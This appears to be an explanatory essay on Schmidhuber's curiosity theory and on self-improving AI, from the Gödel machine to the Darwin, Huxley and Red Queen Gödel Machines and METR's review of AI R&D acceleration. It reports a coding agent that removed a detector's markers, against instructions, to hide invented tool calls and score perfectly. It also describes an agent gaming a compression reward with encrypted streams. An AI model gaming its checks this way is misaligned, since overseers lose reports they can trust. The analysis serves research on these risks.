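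A module wins when it correctly predicts a result that its opponent gets wrong. Once both can predict a regularity, neither can expect to win by betting against it or by betting on noise. Running a program also takes time, which lowers the module's reward per unit of time, so the modules have an incentive to find experiments they can learn from quickly. Schmidhuber reports that they acquired increasingly complex skills in several distinct stages, with and without external reward.

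Schmidhuber also reports that intrinsic reward helped agents collect external reward faster in several of the experiments from 1991 to 2002. But he acknowledges that one can always design an environment in which curiosity makes an agent do worse. He wrote in 2010 that the agents had only a few hours of experience in limited artificial worlds.

None of these early experiments measured compression progress as the formula defines it. Schmidhuber (2006) notes in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* that, to his knowledge, no experiment had yet tested a predictor on its entire history. These tests take longer as the history grows, so the systems relied on recent data. Because recent data can fail to show forgetting, a network that learns a new pattern while forgetting an old one may earn reward without any overall progress, and may earn it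 again by relearning the old one.

### PowerPlay

PowerPlay, which Schmidhuber proposed in 2011, searches for a new task together with a change to its problem solver, using a method such as OOPS. It accepts the pair only if the changed solver can do the new task, which the unchanged solver cannot, and can still do all the earlier ones. Checking the earlier tasks guards against forgetting. PowerPlay then adds the new task to its collection and searches again.

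The search favours pairs that are quick to find and check, so the next task tends to be just beyond the solver's present abilities. PowerPlay thus automates the choice of the next task, which Schmidhuber made by hand for OOPS when he placed the string tasks before the Towers of Hanoi. It measures progress in tasks solved instead of bits saved, though it can also accept a change that makes the solver shorter, or faster at tasks it already handles.

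In 2013 Rupesh Srivastava, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber described experiments in which the solver was a recurrent neural network, which has internal memory. The network kept adding skills for tasks the system invented, often reusing parts of earlier solutions. Since rechecking old tasks takes time, the search tended towards changes that affected few of them. The acceptance test does not require a task to be useful, so the collection may fill up with trivial ones unless the designer chooses the space of possible tasks carefully.

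### Learning progress in language models

Large language models that train on their own output similarly need to generate data they can still learn from. Simply feeding a model its own text leads to model collapse, in which quality deteriorates over successive rounds. Researchers have had some success with filtering the text or changing how the model produces it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that the learning phase now works well and that the open problem is how to choose what to learn from.

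Compression progress applies naturally to language models because their usual training objective already measures code length in bits. The higher the probability a model gives to a text, the shorter the code it needs for that text. Progress on this objective is nearly the same as compression progress, except that the objective leaves out the size of the model.

It is hard to know in advance which data will bring progress. Measuring progress directly may require a full training phase for a single task or piece of data. A text that improved the model last week may no longer improve it today. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that when the model improves after training on a large batch, it is very hard to tell which examples were responsible. A practical system therefore has to estimate progress instead of measuring it, and update the estimate as the model changes.

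One shortcut is to ask a language model which tasks look interesting, as the OMNI method does. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice, since such models have absorbed much human judgement about what is worth learning. But a language model has no special access to the limits of its own knowledge and may be a poor guide in fields people have not explored.

Their own proposal is to predict future progress from past progress. For any piece of data, they consider the length of the shortest program that can produce it within r steps of computation. As r grows, this length stays constant until a shorter program can finish in r steps, and then it drops. They prove that the chance of another drop shrinks exponentially with the time since the last one. Data that have recently yielded a breakthrough therefore deserve more effort than data that have yielded nothing for long.

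The expected progress also depends on the assumed source of the data. Under a prior that favours data with short programs, expected future progress is quadratically larger than under a prior based on length alone. The two researchers confirmed these trends in three simple systems that can in principle perform any computation: a set of string-rewriting rules, a cellular automaton and the minimal programming language Brainfuck. These results support the mathematics, but they are far from showing that the rule would pick good training data for a language model.

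### Beauty, art and jokes

Schmidhuber also uses compression to explain human taste. He claims that, among comparable objects, an observer finds most beautiful the one that takes the fewest bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. The faster that number falls as the observer learns, the more interesting the object is. A beautiful object becomes boring once the observer has nothing left to learn from it. Listeners prefer music with a new pattern that they can easily pick up, because a song heard ten times in a row is too predictable and a wholly unfamiliar style is too irregular.

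Schmidhuber sees scientists and artists as doing much the same thing. A physicist designs experiments hoping to find a law that describes the observations more briefly, while an artist combines familiar things to reveal an unnoticed connection between them. Schmidhuber explains jokes in the same way. One of his examples is the statement that four big F's drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, so the reader needs extra bits to encode it. A moment later the reader sees the connection, saves some of those bits, and laughs.

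The evidence for the theory is thin. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber presents two of his own drawings. One is a woman's face whose main features follow a grid made by dividing the sides of a square into sixteen equal parts. The other shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower, drawn entirely with arcs of circles. He says that some viewers find the face beautiful and that many enjoy discovering how simple the butterfly drawing is. The drawings show that an attractive picture can have a short description, but not that people like it for that reason. A blank page has a shorter description than either drawing, and although Schmidhuber compares only "comparable" objects, he gives no independent test of which objects are comparable.

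Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi provided a better test in 2005. They found that a measure equivalent to the 1995 reward explained some patterns in human gaze better than earlier measures had. But people also look at things they dislike, so gaze is not a direct measure of reward. Schmidhuber describes his other evidence as anecdotal and suggests a direct experiment, in which volunteers learn to predict sequences of events and report how rewarding they find it. If he is right, their ratings should be highest when their predictions are improving fastest and fall once the predictions are perfect.

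### Curiosity as a goal for advanced AI

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, he proposed gains in compression as the best and most moral utility function for an AI, because it would lead the AI to pursue science and art. During the question period, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the paper on tiling agents, objected that the AI could score higher by building a device that encrypts monotonous streams of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* lists the exchange as an alleged case of someone proposing a goal for its attractive results and overlooking stranger ways to achieve it.

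Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a secret 256-bit key. The result looks like noise to an agent without the key, which needs a million bits to store it. Once the agent has the key, it can replace the stream with a short program that writes a million zeros and encrypts them. It earns a reward of nearly a million bits, and the device can start again with a new key. A law of physics may take years to find, and the agent earns the reward for finding it only once.

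The weakness is in the formula itself. Apart from a constant for the initial compressor, the rewards over a lifetime add up to the total number of bits needed to encode each observation when it arrived, minus the size of the final compressed history. The agent therefore earns the most reward from data that take many bits to encode at first and few in the end, whatever the data are about.

Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection in 2009, using a random-number generator whose short starting value, or seed, the agent later obtains. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) works out when the trick succeeds. If C counts only program length, the trick fails. The compressor can store the beginning of the stream and a short program that tries every seed until one fits, so learning the seed doesn't improve compression.

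Schmidhuber also offers a version of C that adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time counts as much as saving one bit. The trick gains little under this version either. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys of the encryption device adds only about 256 to the score, so learning the key would earn roughly 240 bits instead of nearly a million. But no physical machine can carry out that search. A real agent has to store the full stream until the key arrives, and then earns almost the whole million. Looks notes that Schmidhuber intended the principle for agents like this, with limited computing power.

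Looks proposes to weight compression progress by the importance of the data, giving weight to books and human faces but none to the stream. He considers this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer must then decide what matters, which a single principle of curiosity was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky argued more generally against simple goals for AI in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

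In his papers, Schmidhuber gives curiosity a more modest role than it has in the proposal Arbital describes. The agent receives intrinsic reward in addition to reward for outside tasks, and curiosity is worth building in because what the agent learns from it will often help with those tasks later. Schmidhuber assumes an environment "benign enough" for this to work. He also expects intrinsic reward to fade once there is nothing new to learn, so that the agent then acts on its outside goals. This is a reasonable defence of curiosity as an aid to learning, but an encryption device would keep the intrinsic reward from fading, because each new key would let the agent compress more data. The agent's behaviour would then depend on how the designer weights the two rewards, an issue Schmidhuber raises.

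He is also optimistic about how curious AIs would regard people. In interviews he has said that they will be fascinated by life and by their own origins in human civilisation, at least until they fully understand them. The condition matters because, under his formula, an agent earns no further reward from a subject it fully understands. An agent fascinated by people also would not necessarily care about their welfare, since it might learn a great deal from experiments that harm them.

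Yudkowsky doubts that a machine would share human curiosity. He argues in *In Praise of Boredom* that people value a steady supply of moderate novelty for its own sake, whereas an ideal optimising agent could explore in other ways and only as far as its goals required. A designer could make compression progress the goal, as Schmidhuber proposes, but the machine might still be curious about different things than people are. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that what produces learning progress in a human may not do so in an artificial system. They suggest that human and artificial intelligences may eventually come to agree on what is interesting, but do not assume that current language models are close to doing so.

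## Attempts to build self-improving systems, and the debate on recursive self-improvement

A Gödel machine may never find the proof it needs for its first rewrite. The self-modifying learners that Schmidhuber built in the 1990s changed their own code without such a proof, and a procedure called the success-story algorithm later undid any changes that were not followed by a higher rate of reward.

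### The success-story algorithm

Like the Gödel machine, these learners run only once and are never reset. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes the learner as a set of adjustable probabilities over programs, in a language that can express any computation. Some of these programs alter the probabilities, so the learner can change how it modifies itself.

A change may pay off only through later changes that it makes possible. The algorithm therefore counts all the reward since a change, however long ago the learner made it. It keeps a stack of checkpoints v₁, v₂ and so on, each marking the start of a group of changes that are still in force. R(t) is the total reward up to the present step t. Schmidhuber, in *Learning how to Learn Learning Algorithms*, gives the test that the surviving changes must pass:

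R(t)/t < [R(t) − R(v₁)]/(t − v₁) < [R(t) − R(v₂)]/(t − v₂) < …

The average reward per step since each checkpoint must be higher than the average since the checkpoint before it. Suppose a learner has earned 100 units of reward in 1,000 steps, or 0.10 per step. Since a checkpoint at step 600, it has earned 60 units in 400 steps, or 0.15 per step, so the changes made since then seem to have helped. But since a second checkpoint at step 900, it has earned only 10 units in 100 steps, or 0.10 per step, so the algorithm undoes the changes made after step 900 and keeps the earlier ones.

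In a 1997 experiment, two self-modifying agents shared a world with two doors and two keys. The first to reach the goal received a reward of 5, and the other received 3. A trial took 300,000 steps at the start and 5,000 by the end. Schmidhuber attributes the improvement to self-modification alone.

The algorithm cannot determine why reward sped up, so if the world happens to become easier just after a useless change, the algorithm keeps the change, at least until a later check. Undoing a harmful change restores the software but does not repair any damage the learner has done in the world.

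### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build the proof-based design itself. He and Schmidhuber presented the project at a conference in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011) and published a further paper in 2012. Steunebrink described his progress in an interview with MIRI, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*.

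He had written a programming system called Sleight, in which a running program can inspect and alter its own code, variables and record of unfinished procedure calls. Sleight divides the program's work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer, this gave the program about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. By default the examined process pauses, but it can also keep running, in which case the program can observe changes caused by its own inspection. A program running in Sleight can cripple itself but cannot crash the underlying system.

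Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved, but not the proofs. He was still working out how to describe Sleight's rules of operation inside a program that Sleight itself runs, which the machine would need before it could prove anything about its own behaviour. He was consulting MIRI on the project and named the Löbian obstacle as a possible hurdle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, since they are normally designed to reason about things that do not change. A Gödel machine's prover has to reason about a system that includes the prover itself, which changes as it works.

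Steunebrink was not optimistic that anyone could start an "ultimate algorithm" and leave it unsupervised. He expected that people would have to test and correct a growing AI much as they raise a child, and he worked on a second system based on this approach. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a Gödel machine was not feasible until powerful agents based on language models arrived. But the systems built from these agents drop the proof requirement, so they are not Gödel machines in the original sense.

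### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent but confuse another whose model works differently.

Each agent in their system consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model stays frozen, so an agent can rewrite only its scaffold. The system starts with one simple agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it does the following:

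1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, though every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and the more promising agents go on to larger tests.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, which tests repairs to existing Python software, up from 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Agents improved through mundane changes. They learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

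Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive helped. Progress soon slowed when the original agent made all the changes. When the system kept only the latest agent, one bad change made the next improvement harder to reach. The archive keeps agents that score poorly now but might be useful later, much as a curious agent explores beyond its immediate reward. On SWE-bench, the best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their parents.

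The gains carried over to a newer model. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the first agent's scaffold scored 19.0 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent's scaffold scored 59.5 per cent.

However, choosing the best agent by its test score inflates that score. The best agent scored 38.0 per cent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search but 30.7 per cent on the full set, while the first agent had scored about 14 per cent on both. Some of the apparent gain was therefore probably luck or a fit to those 50 tasks.

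A further experiment showed a more serious weakness, which was that an agent could raise its score without fixing the fault being measured. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its imaginary result instead of using the tool, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix this. The scaffold attached special markers to genuine tool use, so a marker in the model's own text showed that the model had invented the call. After only two changes in its line of descent, one agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, against explicit instructions. The model went on inventing tool calls, but the detector could no longer identify them.

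The Gödel machine's proof requirement would not have prevented the agent from gaming the detector if the detector's score had been the utility function. Hiding the detector's code from the agents made such gaming less frequent, but the agent that gamed it in this case could not see the code.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at programming tasks is also good at improving itself. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that this assumption often fails. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, while a weaker one may start a line that keeps improving.

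The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure called clade metaproductivity, which is the expected performance of the best agent that the search will eventually produce in an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants). This number cannot be known in advance, so the search estimates it from the proportion of tests that the clade has passed so far. Suppose agent A passes 30 of 50 tests and its two children pass 20 of 50 each. Agent B passes only 20, but its children pass 35 and 40. A's clade has passed 70 of 150 tests, or 47 per cent, and B's has passed 95, or 63 per cent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine is more likely to choose B to produce the next child, whereas a search based only on the parents' scores would favour A.

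On the two benchmarks, this estimate correlated with metaproductivity at 0.78 and 0.63, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures used by two earlier systems. The best agent solved 56.67 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.33 per cent for the better of the earlier systems, and the search used less than half as many CPU-hours.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a search with access to the true clade metaproductivity could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine under four assumptions: only the final agent's performance counts, the tests can be repeated under the same conditions, finding proofs uses no resources, and every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget. These assumptions remove most of what made the original problem hard, especially the resources needed to search for proofs during the machine's only lifetime. The actual Huxley-Gödel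 Machine also has only an estimate of clade metaproductivity, while the theorem requires the true value.

### Evaluators that change during the search

Both systems rely on a fixed test, which a good enough agent will eventually exhaust or learn to game. Some work, such as writing a scientific paper, has no ready-made test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators improve along with the agents.

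The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, one frozen AI evaluator grades the agents' work while challengers compete to replace it. At the end, a challenger takes over only if it does better on a separate set of examples with known answers, such as software patches that people had accepted or rejected. The system then erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

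On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the best agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks not used in the search. A search with a fixed evaluator reached 75.0 per cent. In a standard scaffold, the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 68.8 per cent with the same low reasoning effort and 83.0 per cent with high effort, so a better scaffold helped about as much as more reasoning.

For paper writing, the acceptance rate rose from 21.8 to 40.5 per cent, but a panel of AI reviewers judged the papers. This is weaker evidence, since the writers may have learned what such reviewers accept. Iacob and colleagues reduced one form of this problem by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted.

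Scaffolds alone can greatly improve a small model's performance. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let agents compare several attempts before editing their code, and raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent. The searches are also getting cheaper. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) report in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* that earlier searches could cost more than $22,000. They have a language model compare the agents' code before running the expensive tests, and reached 35.1 per cent on Polyglot for about $150. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7 per cent in the same setting.

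### What testing gives up

A Gödel machine whose axioms are true carries out a rewrite only if the rewrite is better than continuing to search. The test-based systems lack this guarantee. A high score on a sample of tasks is evidence that an agent is good at similar tasks, but it does not establish that the agent will do well on other tasks or that its descendants will do well. Even the Red Queen Gödel Machine's formal analysis, borrowed from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, holds only within a single epoch.

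The systems can tolerate mistakes because they run in sandboxes, isolated environments where a failed agent does no harm and the search can return to an older one. Once an agent acts in the world, its mistakes may be irreversible. Testing does avoid the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

The systems also leave much of themselves unchanged, whereas a Gödel machine may rewrite any of its software. The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter its language model or the procedure that selects parents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine can alter more, including its evaluators, but its scoring rules stay fixed.

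### Has proof become practical?

One reason for using tests instead of proofs was that proofs were hard to produce, and in 2026 they became much easier to produce. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that had previously taken experts years. These proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*).

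The libraries already had test programs that feed them random inputs to see whether they crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that the programs will finish without crashing for 239 of these test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. The proofs do not establish that the output is correct or useful.

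A proof also covers only the specification it starts from, the formal statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is writing the right specification and choosing realistic assumptions. This part is even harder for a Gödel machine. It is easy to state that a program does not crash, and whether that is true depends on the code and the processor. Whether a rewrite will bring more reward also depends on the people, markets or weather the machine will encounter, and on what later versions of itself will do. Nobody has a reliable formal description of these things, and even a perfect theorem prover cannot supply one.

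More limited uses of proof look realistic. For example, a system could prove that a faster version of a routine gives the same results as the old one, then rely on tests or human judgment to decide whether the extra speed is worthwhile. It could then use proof to guard against damage from its own changes without having to prove that each change raises expected utility.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

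The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than any of these designs. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

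The argument makes it plausible that improvement would continue, but doesn't establish how fast. If the first machine takes a year to design its successor and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. But if each new design is also harder to find, every generation may take a year or longer, and there is no explosion. Schmidhuber's analysis of OOPS gives a reason to expect that new designs will be hard to find, because the search time for new code grows exponentially with its length.

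Schmidhuber calls Good's remarks informal and speculative, and dates the first concrete algorithms for recursive self-improvement to his 1987 diploma thesis. The thesis applied an evolutionary search for programs to the search method itself, then to the method that improved it, and so on. He reserves the term "true" recursive self-improvement for a learning algorithm that is written in a universal programming language and can modify its own code in any computable way, within a framework that keeps only useful changes. This definition excludes adjusting a few settings or reusing what a network learned on one task to speed up another.

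Schmidhuber's claim to priority depends on this definition. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. The survey repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that EURISKO relied on its user to weed out bad rules. That is a reason not to call it autonomous, but it was already a working program that changed its own methods.

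The definition is also hard for current systems to meet. The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code in a universal language, but it cannot change its underlying model. Schmidhuber holds that full self-improvement will require hardware that improves itself in the physical world, as well as software.

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) questions whether self-reference deserves such a central place. He points out that nobody had to build it into today's AI, although many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* expected it to be the secret of intelligence. Language models can discuss themselves because they learned to discuss everything. He thinks the old ideas that proved right were that intelligence is about prediction and that prediction is about compression.

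Aaronson's observation favours Schmidhuber's work on compression over his work on self-reference, though Aaronson is writing about what makes a system intelligent, not how it might improve itself. Recent self-improving systems still fit the observation, since a coding agent edits its own scaffold with the same tools it uses on any other program and needs no special mechanism for referring to itself.

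### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies now use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for AI systems that do a growing share of the work of developing their successors. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. The new model is trained separately from the old one, so this process is closer to Good's machine, which designs a better machine, than to Schmidhuber's program, which rewrites itself. People still take part in the work.

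The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the rate on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

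METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If a year now brings two years of progress at the old rate, AI would account for roughly 0.8 of the extra year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to stop further acceleration over the next year.

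Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose the redactions, but it reports that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

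Readers have drawn opposite conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks consist of tasks whose answers a computer can check, the kind on which recent training methods improve performance most. He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished research papers. The agents handled the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

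The objection limits what the benchmark figures can show about research judgement. It does not explain away the acceleration, because writing and testing code is a large part of AI research and computers can often check that work. But a doubled rate is not yet an explosion in Good's sense, which would require each generation of models to raise the rate again. METR's figures cover only about a year of faster progress.
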